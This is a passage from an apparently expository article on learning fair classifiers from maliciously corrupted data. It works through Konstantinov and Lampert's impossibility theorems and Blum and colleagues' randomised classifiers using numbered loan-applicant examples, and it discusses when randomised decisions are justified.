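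The hardness result is more useful to a company that sells one learning method to many banks. The company cannot truthfully promise that its method will be nearly as fair as possible for every finite set of rules a customer might supply, however the data are corrupted. To promise more than the general guarantee, it has to assume something about the customer's rules, the population or the corruption. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest studying weaker adversaries, and they cite earlier evidence that even a small dataset known to be clean can help a great deal.

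### Which single spaces are hard

For fairness on corrupted data, there seems to be no published counterpart of the VC dimension that separates individual hypothesis spaces that are hard to learn from those that are easy. In the closest later work, Blum and colleagues prove guarantees for any H with at least one member that satisfies the fairness constraint. But their learner may return randomised classifiers from outside H, so the guarantees do not show on which spaces a proper, deterministic learner must fail.

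In terms of excess deviation alone, a space is easy if it contains a constant, has only one member, or resembles the postcode rules, with many near-constants whose exceptions do not overlap. It is hard if there are four inputs on which its members show only the two patterns from Konstantinov and Lampert's proof. These conditions do not settle many other spaces, such as income rules whose thresholds must lie within a range that excludes both constants.

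A full characterisation would need a quantity that can either rise or fall when H gains a member, whereas the VC dimension never falls. For the weighted objective, the quantity would also have to depend on λ, because the four-member space in the table above is hard at λ = 0.1 and easy at λ = 1.

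## A hypothesis space on which no learner can be both fair and accurate

Konstantinov and Lampert prove their hardness result for demographic parity using a hypothesis space with two members. This space is small enough to work through with numbers, both as it is and after the bank adds always-1 to it.

### The malicious adversary

The malicious adversary controls each training record independently with probability α and has unlimited computing time. Its only limit is that it cannot choose which records it controls. Surveys, crowdsourced labels and scraped web pages contain errors that nobody can list in advance, and a learner that can handle the worst possible errors can handle any of these, although Konstantinov and Lampert describe the setting as mostly of theoretical interest.

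A stronger "nasty" adversary sees the clean sample before choosing which records to corrupt. Under mild conditions, the lowest error that deterministic classifiers can guarantee is α/(1 − α) against the malicious adversary and 2α against the nasty one (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*). Konstantinov and Lampert chose the malicious adversary because even this weaker one is enough for a strong impossibility result.

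### Two populations that produce the same data

Let α be 1/21, or about 4.8%, so that α/(1 − α) is exactly 0.05. Group 0 makes up 20% of the population. There are four types of applicant, and the classifiers' only input is the type. The bank faces one of two possible populations of 1,000 people, which differ only in types 3 and 4.

| Type | Applicants | In population 3 | In population 4 | h_3 | h_4 |
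|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 775 | group 1, would repay | group 1, would repay | approves | approves |
| 2 | 175 | group 0, would default | group 0, would default | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | 25 | group 0, would repay | group 1, would default | approves | refuses |
| 4 | 25 | group 1, would default | group 0, would repay | refuses | approves |

The hypothesis space H contains only h_3 and h_4. In population 3, h_3 makes no mistakes. It approves 25 of the 200 people in group 0 and 775 of the 800 in group 1, so its demographic parity deviation is 0.96875 − 0.125 = 0.84375. Classifier h_4 misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 people, so its risk is 0.05. It approves nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, so its deviation is 1. In population 4, the risks and deviations of the two classifiers are swapped.

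Suppose the bank collects 1,050 records. On average the adversary controls 50, which leaves 1,000 clean records in the proportions of the table. If the true population is population 3, the adversary turns half of its records into type 3 applicants from group 1 who default and the other half into type 4 applicants from group 0 who repay, which are the applicants the bank would have seen in population 4. If the true population is population 4, the adversary inserts the corresponding applicants from population 3.

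Either way, the bank sees on average 775 applicants of type 1, 175 of type 2 and 50 each of types 3 and 4. Within each of types 3 and 4, half the applicants are in group 0 and repay, and half are in group 1 and default. A single record has exactly the same distribution in both populations, so the bank cannot tell the populations apart even with unlimited records.

As in the earlier argument about error, any learner is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two populations. When it is wrong, its classifier's risk is 0.05 higher, and its deviation 0.15625 higher, than those of the best classifier in H.

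The theorem bounds only how much a classifier's unfairness exceeds that of the right classifier, and in this example even the right classifier is very unfair. A regulator who rejects any lender with a deviation above 0.2 would reject both classifiers, with or without the adversary.

### Why small groups suffer most

The wrong classifier refuses 25 people in group 0 whom the right one approves, which lowers that group's approval rate by 25/200 = 0.125. It also approves 25 more people in group 1, but this raises the larger group's rate by only 25/800 = 0.03125. The two changes add up to the excess of 0.15625. If group 0 were smaller, the same 25 refusals would lower its approval rate more.

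With P_0 and P_1 for the groups' shares of the population, Theorem 1 states that for every α below 1/2 and every P_0 up to 1/2, some finite hypothesis space has the following property. For every learner there are a population and an adversary such that, with probability at least 1/2,

- the excess risk is at least min{α/(1 − α), 2P_0P_1}
- the excess deviation is at least min{α/(2P_0P_1(1 − α)), 1}.

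With α still at 1/21, these bounds depend on the size of the minority as follows.

| Minority share | Excess risk | Excess deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.53 |
| 2% | 0.039 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the adversary does not need all the records it controls. The right classifier there approves 98% of each group, while the wrong one rejects everyone in the minority and approves everyone else. A bank that looks only at overall accuracy would see a difference of less than four percentage points.

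For small α, the excess risk grows in proportion to α and the excess deviation in proportion to α/P_0. Halving the minority's share P_0 therefore has about the same effect on fairness as doubling the corruption α.

A nasty adversary can do more damage with the same construction because it can pick out the type 3 and type 4 applicants. If these make up 2α of all applicants, the adversary can rewrite half of them as their counterparts from the other population, which again makes the two populations look identical. With α = 1/21 and a minority of 20%, the excess risk rises to 0.095 and the excess deviation to 0.30.

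### Adding always-1

Suppose the bank adds always-1 to H. In both populations 200 of the 1,000 applicants would default, so always-1 has a risk of 0.2 and a deviation of 0. The weighted objective R + λD gives these scores:

- the right classifier scores 0.84375λ
- the wrong classifier scores 0.05 + λ
- always-1 scores 0.2.

The right classifier is the best of the three when 0.84375λ is below 0.2, that is, when λ is below about 0.237. Above that value, always-1 is the best in both populations, so the learner can return it without using the data and have no excess.

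For smaller values of λ, consider a deterministic learner with unlimited data. Since the data look the same in both populations, it returns the same classifier in both. If it returns h_3 or h_4, it is wrong in one of them, and its excess there is

(0.05 + λ) − 0.84375λ = 0.05 + 0.15625λ.

If the learner returns always-1, its excess is 0.2 − 0.84375λ in both cases, which equals the excess from a wrong guess at λ = 0.15. Below that value, always-1 has a larger excess than a wrong guess, so adding it to the hypothesis space does not help the learner. Above it, always-1 is the safer choice, and the unavoidable excess shrinks to zero as λ rises to 0.237.

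| λ | Right classifier | Wrong classifier | Always-1 | Unavoidable excess without always-1 | Unavoidable excess with always-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.169 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.097 | 0 |

A learner could also toss a coin to choose between h_3 and h_4. In each population, its average excess is then half that of a wrong guess. By that measure, always-1 is the better choice only when λ exceeds about 0.19, and it still removes the excess entirely when λ exceeds 0.237.

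Adding always-1 also changes the result if we compare risk and deviation separately. No other classifier in the enlarged space has a deviation of 0, so none dominates always-1. A learner can therefore reach the Pareto front in both populations by returning always-1, even though always-1 is wrong about a fifth of the applicants.

### Populations where the constant does not help

These thresholds are specific to the two populations in the proof, and a different pair of populations can make the same three classifiers hard to choose between at every λ. Always-1 has the advantage in the original populations because nearly everyone in group 1 would repay and nearly everyone in group 0 would default, so any accurate classifier is unfair.

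Suppose instead that types 1 and 2 each include people from both groups. Of the 500 people of type 1, who would all repay, 80 are in group 0 and 420 in group 1. Of the 450 people of type 2, who would all default, 95 are in group 0 and 355 in group 1. Types 3 and 4 are unchanged, so group 0 still makes up 20% of the population and the adversary can use the same trick.

The right classifier still makes no mistakes, but it now approves 105 of 200 people in group 0 and 420 of 800 in group 1. Both rates are 52.5%, so its deviation is 0. The wrong classifier approves 40% of group 0 and about 55.6% of group 1. Its risk is 0.05 and its deviation is 0.15625, which equal the excesses in Theorem 1. Always-1 has a deviation of 0 but a risk of 0.475.

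The right classifier now scores 0 at every λ, so always-1 is never the best choice. A learner that guesses between h_3 and h_4 risks an excess of 0.05 + 0.15625λ, while one that returns always-1 has a certain excess of 0.475. The unavoidable excess is 0.206 at λ = 1 and stops growing at λ = 2.72, beyond which always-1 has the smaller excess. Adding always-0 makes no difference, because its risk is higher, at 0.525.

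A hypothesis space is hard at a given λ if at least one pair of populations makes it hard. The space that contains h_3, h_4 and both constants is still hard at λ = 1 because, although always-1 solves the problem on the original populations, another pair makes the space hard. In this space, λ changes the size of the unavoidable excess but never reduces it to zero.

As before, no learner can reliably reach the Pareto front either, because the right classifier dominates the others in the space and no learner can reliably identify it. A learner can still avoid unfairness by choosing Always-1, but Always-1 misclassifies 475 people in 1,000.

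### Equal opportunity

Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for equal opportunity. Let P_10 be the share of the population that is in group 0 and would repay, and P_11 the same share for group 1, with P_10 no larger than P_11. For some finite hypothesis space, and for every learner, there are a population and an adversary such that, with probability at least 1/2,

- the excess risk is at least min{α/(1 − α), 2P_10, 2(1 − P_10 − P_11)}
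- the excess deviation is at least min{α/(2(1 − α)P_10), 1, (1 − P_10 − P_11)/P_10}.

The proof needs a fifth type of applicant. If we use the shares from the loan table, P_10 is 0.1 and P_11 is 0.6. A population of 1,000 then looks like this, with the same dispute over types 3 and 4 as before:

| Type | Applicants | Who they are | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | group 1, would repay | both classifiers approve |
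| 2 | 75 | group 0, would repay | both approve |
| 3 and 4 | 25 each | one type is in group 0 and would repay, the other is in group 1 and would default | each classifier approves one type |
| 5 | 275 | group 0, would default | both refuse |

The right classifier makes no mistakes and approves everyone who would repay, so its risk and deviation are both 0. The wrong classifier refuses 25 of the 100 people in group 0 who would repay and approves 25 people in group 1 who would default, so its risk is 0.05 and its deviation is 0.25.

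Always-1 is never the best classifier here, whatever the value of λ, because its risk is 0.3 and the right classifier's risk is 0. Its only use is to avoid the excess risk of a wrong guess, which is 0.05 + 0.25λ and is greater than 0.3 when λ exceeds 1.

For small α, the excess deviation grows in proportion to α/P_10. A group can be fairly large and still contain few people who would repay, so equal opportunity can be fragile even when demographic parity is not. If members of group 0 who would repay make up 1% of the population, and at least as many applicants would default, an adversary that controls 2% of the records can cause an excess deviation of 1.

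### Unfairness with no loss of accuracy

A bank may notice that a classifier makes too many mistakes, but it is less likely to notice unfairness that leaves accuracy unchanged. Konstantinov and Lampert worry most about systems that do not record the applicant's group when they make a decision, because unfairness in these systems could last for years.

Theorem 3 shows that an adversary can cause this kind of unfairness under demographic parity. The construction is the same as for Theorem 1, except that everyone of types 3 and 4 would repay. In one population type 3 is in group 0 and type 4 in group 1, and in the other the groups are reversed. In both populations, each classifier refuses 25 people who would repay, so its risk is 0.025. The deviations are still 0.84375 and 1. The adversary hides the difference by inserting applicants of types 3 and 4 with the wrong group and the correct label.

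Whatever the learner returns has the lowest risk in H, but with probability at least 1/2 it has an excess deviation of at least

min{α/(2P_0P_1(1 − α)), 1}.

The paper's appendix proves this bound. The main text states a weaker one, min{α/(2P_0), 1}, which gives 0.12 instead of 0.16 in the example.

The result depends on H excluding the classifier that approves types 1, 3 and 4. This classifier would make no mistakes in either population, and the learner could find it because the corrupted records of types 3 and 4 have correct labels. If H included it, a learner that minimizes risk would have only this one candidate, whose deviation is 0.875 in both populations, and the adversary could not affect the choice.

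Theorem 4 gives a similar bound for equal opportunity, with an excess deviation of at least

min{α/(2(1 − α)P_10), 1} × (1 − P_10/P_11).

With the shares in the loan table, this is 0.21. If the two groups contain equally many people who would repay, the last factor is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. Konstantinov and Lampert believe this factor comes from their method of proof, but they had no construction that avoids it.

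A small change to their populations avoids it when the groups are equal. Suppose 300 people in each group would repay. Of these, 25 from one group are in type 3 and 25 from the other are in type 4. Another 25 from group 0 look exactly like the 400 applicants who would default, so both classifiers refuse those 25 too. The right classifier refuses 25 of the 300 in each group, so its deviation is 0. The wrong one refuses 50 in group 0 and none in group 1, so its deviation is 1/6. Both classifiers are wrong about 50 people, and the adversary can still make the two populations look identical.

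### Learners that limit the damage

*On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, a shorter workshop paper by Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), presents hardness results without upper bounds. The full paper also proves that two relatively simple kinds of learner keep the excess close to these limits.

One learner calculates the risk and the deviation of every classifier on the corrupted data and returns the classifier with the lowest weighted objective. It works for every hypothesis space of finite VC dimension, every population and every malicious adversary of power α. Theorem 5 states that, for demographic parity and with enough data, its excess on the weighted objective is very probably at most

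3α + λ × 4α/(P_0/3 + α),

plus a sampling error that disappears as n grows. Theorem 6 gives the same bound for equal opportunity, with P_10 in place of P_0.

The adversary very probably controls fewer than 1.5αn records, so it can change any classifier's measured risk by at most 1.5α. It can lower the measured risk of the classifier that the learner returns and raise that of the best classifier, which gives the first term, 3α. For the second term, suppose a group has C clean records and the adversary adds B more. The group's measured approval rate then moves by at most B/(B + C). In the example of 1,050 records above, the adversary can add 50 records to the minority's 200 and move its measured approval rate by up to 0.2.

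For α = 1/21 and a minority of 20%, Theorem 5 bounds the excess by 0.14 + 1.67λ. The fairness term is uninformative here because no deviation can exceed 1. Much of the looseness comes from safety margins in the proof, which cover the case of 50% fewer clean records and 50% more corrupted ones than expected. With unlimited data these margins are unnecessary, and a direct count bounds the excess by 0.10 + 0.40λ. The fairness term in Theorem 5 becomes informative when α is below P_0/9, or about 2.2% for this minority.

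The sampling error can also be large. For a space of VC dimension 1, such as the income rules, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling part of the fairness term in the proof falls below 0.1 only with about 28 million records.

The other learner does not use a λ. It lists the classifiers whose measured risk is close to the lowest in H, lists those whose measured deviation is close to the lowest, and returns any classifier on both lists. If the lists do not overlap, it returns an arbitrary member of H. Theorems 7 and 8 bound its excess risk by 6α and its excess deviation by 8α/(P_0/3 + α), again plus sampling error. For equal opportunity, P_10 replaces P_0.

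This learner needs α and the relevant group frequency to determine what counts as close. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating them by having a trusted authority check a small random sample of the data.

The guarantee also requires H to contain a classifier that is at least as good as every other member on both risk and deviation. If H contains a constant, this classifier must be both perfectly fair and the most accurate in H, so adding always-1 to the original two-member space violates the requirement. Under equal opportunity, the requirement is met whenever H contains a classifier that makes no mistakes, because such a classifier is also perfectly fair.

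In that last case, called the realisable case, Theorem 9 shows that a variant of the second learner needs less data if H is finite. The variant keeps the classifiers that misclassify at most a fraction 1.5α of the corrupted records and reject few people labelled 1 in either group. Always-1 rejects nobody, so it always meets the second condition, but it fails the first unless almost all the records have label 1.

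With P_10 fixed, the number of records this learner needs grows in proportion to 1/α, compared with 1/α² for the others. If the corruption falls from 1% to 0.1%, it needs about ten times as much data to benefit fully, while the others need about a hundred times as much. The saving is possible because the right classifier makes no errors on clean data. A few hundred records are usually enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from 0%, but distinguishing 31% from 30% takes thousands.

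### What "order-optimal" means for a particular bank

Konstantinov and Lampert call their guarantees order-optimal for the class of finite hypothesis spaces. For demographic parity, the lower bound on any learner's excess, which holds for some finite space, and the guaranteed upper bound, which holds for every finite space, are both of order α for risk and α/P_0 for deviation. So no learner for the whole class can keep its excess deviation proportional to α regardless of how small the minority is.

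Comparing the bounds by order ignores constant factors, which are substantial here. With 0.1% corruption and a minority of 20%, the unavoidable excess is about 0.001 + 0.003λ, while Theorem 5 allows 0.003 + 0.059λ. The fairness terms differ by a factor of 19, so a better learner or a better proof could make a practical difference. The comparison also assumes unlimited data and ignores computing time. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open whether their lower bounds are also of the right order against a nasty adversary.

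A guarantee that is order-optimal for the class can be far from the best possible for one bank's own rules. With the three-member space, λ = 1 and the original two populations, always-1 scores 0.21 on the corrupted data and the other two classifiers score 0.91 each. The first learner therefore returns always-1, which is in fact the best choice, so its excess is zero, although Theorem 5 would allow 1.81. On the second pair of populations, no learner using the same three classifiers can avoid an excess of 0.206.

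The lower bounds apply only to learners that must return a deterministic classifier from H. Blum and colleagues avoid these bounds by allowing randomised classifiers from outside H.

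## What changes when randomised classifiers are allowed

The randomised classifiers that Blum and colleagues allow mix each classifier in H with a coin toss. For a classifier h and two numbers p and q between 0 and 1, the mixed classifier follows h with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it ignores the applicant and predicts 1 with probability q. Its probability of approving x is therefore

(1 − p) h(x) + pq.

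The enlarged space, PQ(H), contains these mixtures for every h in H and every p and q. The learner may also choose a different member of PQ(H) for each group, so each decision requires knowing the applicant's group.

The mixture is h when p = 0, and when p = 1 it approves each person with probability q, so PQ(H) contains every constant classifier even if H contains none. Because constant classifiers are trivially fair, a guarantee about fairness alone would be trivial to satisfy.

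Blum and colleagues avoid this by measuring accuracy as well. Their learner must return a classifier whose rates are exactly equal on the corrupted data. The classifier's accuracy loss is its risk in the true population minus the risk of h*, the most accurate fair classifier in the original H. They assume that H contains at least one fair classifier, and they ignore sampling error. If h* makes no mistakes and half the applicants would repay, every constant has a loss of 0.5, however few records the adversary controls. The guarantee is still empty when h* is itself a constant, as in spaces whose only fair members are constants.

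### Demographic parity

Suppose group 0 is 10% of the population and half of each group would repay. The classifier h* is right about everyone, so it approves half of each group. An adversary of power α = 0.01 controls about 100 of the bank's 10,000 records. The clean records include 990 people from group 0, of whom h* approves 495. If the adversary replaces its 100 records with group 0 applicants whom h* refuses, that group's measured approval rate falls to 495/1,090, or 45.4%. The rate in group 1 stays at 50%, so h* looks unfair and the learner may not return it.

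The learner can repair h* by approving some refused applicants in group 0 at random. The corrupted data contain 595 of them, and approving each with probability 0.084 brings the measured rate back to 50%. In the true population, group 0 makes up a tenth of all applicants and h* refuses half of the group, so the repair changes 0.42% of all decisions and raises the risk by 0.0042.

In general, the adversary can move the measured approval rate of a group with population share r by at most

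α / ((1 − α) r + α).

The learner can undo the shift by changing decisions for at most the same share of the group. Multiplying that share by r gives the share of all applicants affected. The limits for α = 0.01 are as follows.

| Group's share of the population | Largest shift in its rate | Largest share of all applicants affected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.503 | 0.005 |

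The adversary can change a small group's rate a lot, but correcting the rate affects few people. Blum and colleagues add up the effects on both groups and prove that PQ(H) always contains a classifier that looks fair and has a loss of at most 2α/(1 − α).

A learner that does not know h* can search the classifiers in PQ(H) that look fair for the one with the fewest mistakes on the corrupted data. Searching on corrupted data adds at most another α/(1 − α) to the loss, so the total loss is at most about 0.03 when α = 0.01. A loss of order α is unavoidable even without a fairness requirement, so demographic parity changes only the constant factor.

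### Equal opportunity

The same 100 records do much more damage under equal opportunity if the adversary labels them 1. They look like group 0's defaulters, so h* refuses them, and its measured true positive rate in group 0 falls from 100% to 495/595, or 83.2%, while the rate in group 1 stays at 100%.

The 100 refused applicants with label 1 are all fakes, and they look exactly like the 495 real defaulters in group 0. To bring the rate back to 100%, the learner must approve both, and so everyone in group 0. The real defaulters there are 5% of the population, so the loss is 0.05. The learner could instead lower group 1's rate to 83.2% by refusing good applicants at random, but the loss would then be 0.076. A compromise between the two has a loss of at least 0.05, so no classifier that looks fair can do better, whether or not it comes from PQ(H).

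Blum and colleagues compare the learner's task to finding a needle in a haystack. In their example, a classifier has a true positive rate of 95% in one group, and the adversary pushes the measured rate up to 100%. The learner would have to identify the corrupted records to undo this exactly, so it may be easier to raise the other group's rate to 100% as well. But random refusals can also lower an inflated rate with fairly little loss of accuracy. The more damaging attack, which their lower-bound proof uses, is to push down a rate that is close to 1. To raise it again, the learner would have to approve more people, almost all of whom would default.

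This attack does the most damage when the group's population share is about √α, which is 10% here. If the group is smaller, the learner can change every decision in it and lose no more than the group's share. If the group is larger and at least some minimum fraction of it, such as 5%, would repay, the adversary can move its rate only by an amount of order √α. The learner can then make the rates match by changing a similar share of decisions at random. The loss is of order √α in either case. With α = 0.0001 and a group of 1%, the same example gives a loss of 0.005, fifty times the corruption.

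### Other criteria

For equalized odds, the loss need not shrink as α does. If group 0 makes up no more than α of the population, the adversary can add a copy of each of its records with the opposite label. Any classifier's true positive rate in group 0 then equals its false positive rate, because the people who repay look identical to those who default. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, so they must also equal each other in group 1, and the classifier there is no more informative than a constant. If half of group 1 would repay, the classifier is wrong about half of the group, although h* may have made no mistakes.

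The same copies undermine predictive parity when each group must have some approvals. Half the approved people in group 0 now appear to default, so half of those approved in group 1 must default too. The copies also undermine parity calibration, which Blum and colleagues introduce. It requires calibrated scores and the same distribution of scores in both groups. Everyone in group 0 must receive a score of 0.5, so everyone in group 1 must too.

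Calibration alone is much more robust, because the learner can adjust each group's scores separately. If a tenth of the records with some score are corrupt, the correct score for those records moves by at most 0.1. Averaged over all scores, the change is of order α. This assumes the learner can introduce new score values after the adversary has acted.

| Criterion | Worst accuracy loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
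| Demographic parity | order α | Random changes to a few decisions restore a group's rate |
| Calibration | order α | The learner can correct each group's scores separately |
| Equal opportunity | order √α | Raising a rate near 1 means approving many defaulters |
| Equalized odds | does not shrink with α | A small group's data can become pure noise, and the large group must match it |
| Predictive parity | does not shrink with α | The same, for repayment rates among approved people |
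| Parity calibration | does not shrink with α | The same, for scores |
| Minimax error | does not shrink with α | The adversary controls the error rate of a very small group |

Minimax error means minimising the error of the group with the highest error. Blum and colleagues treat this criterion only informally. Under it, the loss is in that group's error and may barely affect overall accuracy.

### Comparison with the earlier impossibility

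Blum and colleagues write that proper learners suffer an accuracy loss that does not shrink with α, and credit this to Konstantinov and Lampert. But the excess risk in Theorem 1 is at most α/(1 − α), so it is already of order α. The excess unfairness in the true population does grow large in Theorem 1, but Blum and colleagues do not measure it. The theorem by Blum and colleagues also does not apply to the two-classifier space in the original proof, because neither classifier is fair in either population.

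It does apply to the other pair of four-type populations, where the right classifier makes no mistakes and satisfies demographic parity. Let H contain h_3, h_4 and both constant classifiers, with α = 1/21. On the corrupted data, h_3 and h_4 each approve 105 of 225 people in group 0 (46.7%) and 445 of 825 in group 1 (53.9%). A proper learner that must be exactly fair on this data can therefore return only a constant classifier, and the better one has a risk of 0.475. The constant loss that Blum and colleagues describe thus follows from their requirement of exact fairness on corrupted data.

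Using group membership does not help a deterministic learner here. The learner can choose a different member of H for each group, but the available rates are 0%, 46.7% and 100% in group 0 and 0%, 53.9% and 100% in group 1, so the rates are equal only when both groups get the same constant classifier.

Randomising without using the group does not help either. If p and q are the same for everyone, the gap between the groups is multiplied by 1 − p, so it reaches zero only when p = 1, which again makes the classifier constant.

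The learner must be able to randomise and to treat the two groups differently. If it randomly approves 3 in 22 of the refused applicants in group 0 and leaves decisions for group 1 unchanged, both measured rates are 53.9%. The table shows the effect of this correction in the true population when the learner starts from the right classifier and when it starts from the wrong one.

| | Gap on corrupted data | True risk (right / wrong) | True gap (right / wrong) |
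|---|---|---|---|
| h_3 or h_4, unchanged | 0.073 | 0 / 0.050 | 0 / 0.156 |
| Corrected for group 0 | 0 | 0.013 / 0.060 | 0.065 / 0.074 |
| Always-1 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |

For a learner that must appear exactly fair on the corrupted data, group-specific randomisation therefore reduces the loss from 0.475 to at most 0.060. A learner allowed a measured gap of 0.08 can instead return h_3 or h_4 unchanged, with a risk of at most 0.05. Konstantinov and Lampert never require exact fairness on the corrupted data, so their learners can have small excess risk without randomising.

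The correction also does not remove the true unfairness. It halves the gap in the worse case, but introduces one for the right classifier, which was perfectly fair before. More generally, a classifier with equal rates on the corrupted data can have a true gap of up to α/((1 − α)P_0 + α), where P_0 is the smaller group's share. For small α this is about α/P_0, the same order as the excess unfairness in Theorem 1.

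Konstantinov and Lampert study classifiers that use only an applicant's features. In their populations, knowing the group would help a great deal, because applicants of types 3 and 4 would all repay in group 0 and all default in group 1. A rule that approves type 1, and approves types 3 and 4 only in group 0, makes no mistakes in either population. But no member of PQ(H) approves both types 3 and 4 while refusing type 2, so the learner would need both the group and a richer hypothesis space.

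### Optimal robust learning also needs classifiers outside H

Randomisation also helps when accuracy is the only goal, because it halves the limit on error under malicious corruption to α/(2(1 − α)). But Blanc proves that a learner cannot always reach this limit by choosing at random among members of H.

To see why, suppose there are 20 kinds of applicant and H contains 20 rules, each approving one kind and refusing the rest. The adversary has power 0.05. In the corrupted data, all 20 kinds are equally common and every record has label 0.

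Any mixture of the rules gives at least one of them a weight of 1/20 or less. Suppose this rule is the correct one, and that it approves kind 7. The data are consistent with this if no real applicant is of kind 7 and the adversary invented every record of that kind. Each of the other 19 rules then wrongly approves one nineteenth of the real applicants, so the mixture has an error of at least 0.05, compared with the optimal guarantee of 0.026.

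In this example the learner needs always-0, which classifies every real applicant correctly. No mixture of the 20 rules is always-0, because every rule approves someone. Blanc uses classifiers outside H by randomising over majority votes of up to seven rules from H. In a vote among three rules that approve different kinds of applicant, at least two refuse any given applicant, so the majority vote is always-0.

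These theorems bound error but do not guarantee equal rates. They relate to fairness through multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor's errors to be nearly uncorrelated with every classifier in a chosen set. If the set includes indicators of group membership, the average prediction in each group must be close to the average label there. Blanc proves that, when an adversary corrupts only labels, a randomised classifier has optimal error if and only if it is multiaccurate with respect to H.

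Under malicious corruption, a learner can convert a predictor that is multiaccurate and calibrated into one with optimal error, but this takes more data than the direct method. Neither result implies demographic parity. On the loan table, for example, multiaccuracy across groups would require average approval probabilities near 0.5 and 0.75.

### When randomisation helps on clean data

Fair classifiers can benefit from randomisation even if nobody has tampered with the data. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example that can be scaled to 800 applicants. The 400 people in group 1 all have the same features, and 300 of them would repay. Group 0 has 200 people of one kind, half of whom would repay, and 200 of another kind, who would all default.

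A deterministic rule must approve all of group 1 or none of it, so only the two constant classifiers satisfy demographic parity, and each misclassifies half the applicants. A randomised rule can approve half of group 1 at random and, in group 0, approve only the type of applicant that sometimes repays. Both approval rates are then 50%, and the risk falls to 0.375.

Agarwal and Deshpande show that when a rule may use the group, the best parity-fair rule ranks the people in each group by their probability of repaying and approves the same top share r of each group. It needs a lottery only if a group's cutoff falls among people who look alike. The risk is convex and piecewise linear in r, so some optimal r puts at least one group's cutoff between two kinds of applicant. That group needs no lottery, so with two groups, at most one does.

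Similar results hold for equal opportunity. But in some populations, such as the 800 applicants described by Pinzón and colleagues, no randomised classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than always predicting 1.

Randomisation matters less when no single kind of applicant is common, because a deterministic rule can then split the population in almost any proportion. Under the same condition, Blanc shows how to convert a randomised classifier into a deterministic one with similar error. Konstantinov and Lampert's proof uses populations with only four kinds of applicant, which are far from meeting this condition.

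On real datasets, randomisation often makes little difference. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) compared randomised and deterministic versions of two methods on four datasets under a strict demographic parity constraint. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points, and the deterministic version was more accurate in six of the eight comparisons. Its measured bias was usually slightly higher, by at most about 0.011.

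### Different decisions for identical people

The main objection to randomised classifiers is that two people with identical applications may get different answers. The same person may also get a different answer on another day, a practical limitation that Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge. This gives refused applicants a reason to keep applying. If the bank approves applicants it would otherwise refuse with probability 0.084, as in the demographic parity example above, someone who applies 12 times has about a 65% chance of being approved at least once.

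One response is to make the random choices once and keep them. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) compares ways to do this. An earlier method uses a hash function to turn each applicant's features into a fixed but random-looking cutoff, and approves the applicant if their approval probability reaches it. This keeps overall approval rates close to the intended ones if no large group of applicants shares the same hash input. But very similar people can get unrelated cutoffs, and Wu and colleagues prove that this can make the method almost as unfair to them as independent coin tosses.

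Using a single random cutoff for everyone preserves individual fairness in expectation, but the overall rates may be far from the intended ones. In the demographic parity example, all the refused people in group 0 have an approval probability of 0.084. A single cutoff would approve all of them with probability 0.084 and none otherwise, and in either case the two groups' rates would no longer match. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which similar people are likely to share a cutoff and dissimilar people usually have different ones.

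None of these methods can separate people whose features are identical, like the 400 people in group 1 above. The bank could draw lots by application number instead, which would make each person's answer permanent, but identical applicants would still get different answers.

Deterministic rules can also be inconsistent, because a fixed cutoff gives opposite answers to two people whose scores fall just on either side of it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who change their features to get a better decision. It draws the cutoff at random from a distribution whose probability density never exceeds a limit L, so two people's chances of approval differ by at most L times the difference in their scores.

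A deterministic classifier's predictions can also depend on chance during training. In an example from *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), 100 models from the same learning process all give the same prediction about one defendant's risk of reoffending, but their predictions for another defendant are split. A court that uses only one of these models gets a definite prediction for both defendants and cannot see how arbitrary the second one is.

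*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have claims to a good even when there is not enough for all of them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, and a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have a slightly smaller chance rather than none. Lotteries can also stop the same person from being refused everywhere when many employers or lenders rely on the same model. Jain and colleagues note that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor.

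This argument only partly supports the random corrections in PQ(H). Broome's lotteries give people with stronger claims a better chance, whereas a PQ(H) classifier has at most two approval probabilities in each group. In the demographic parity example, the people in group 0 who benefit from the lottery would all default, and the bank holds the lottery only because an adversary has distorted the group's measured approval rate. The case for a lottery is stronger in Agarwal and Deshpande's example, where the 400 people in group 1 look the same to the bank and demographic parity allows it to approve only half of them.

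## Requirements that a constant classifier cannot meet

A constant classifier satisfies any guarantee that limits only the gap between two groups, so a useful guarantee needs a second requirement. Researchers have proposed several, and for each we can work out how a constant classifier scores and whether another uninformative rule can pass.

### Accuracy above the trivial level

The simplest requirement is that accuracy must exceed τ, the accuracy of the best constant classifier. By definition, no constant classifier can meet this requirement. On the loan table, τ is 0.70, and the bank's ordinary classifier meets the requirement with an accuracy of 0.79.

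A nearly constant classifier can also pass. If the bank approves everyone except one person who would default, its accuracy is 0.701. Requiring accuracy to exceed τ by a margin, such as five percentage points, excludes this classifier. But in some populations, such as the 800 applicants described by Pinzón and colleagues, no classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and have accuracy above τ.

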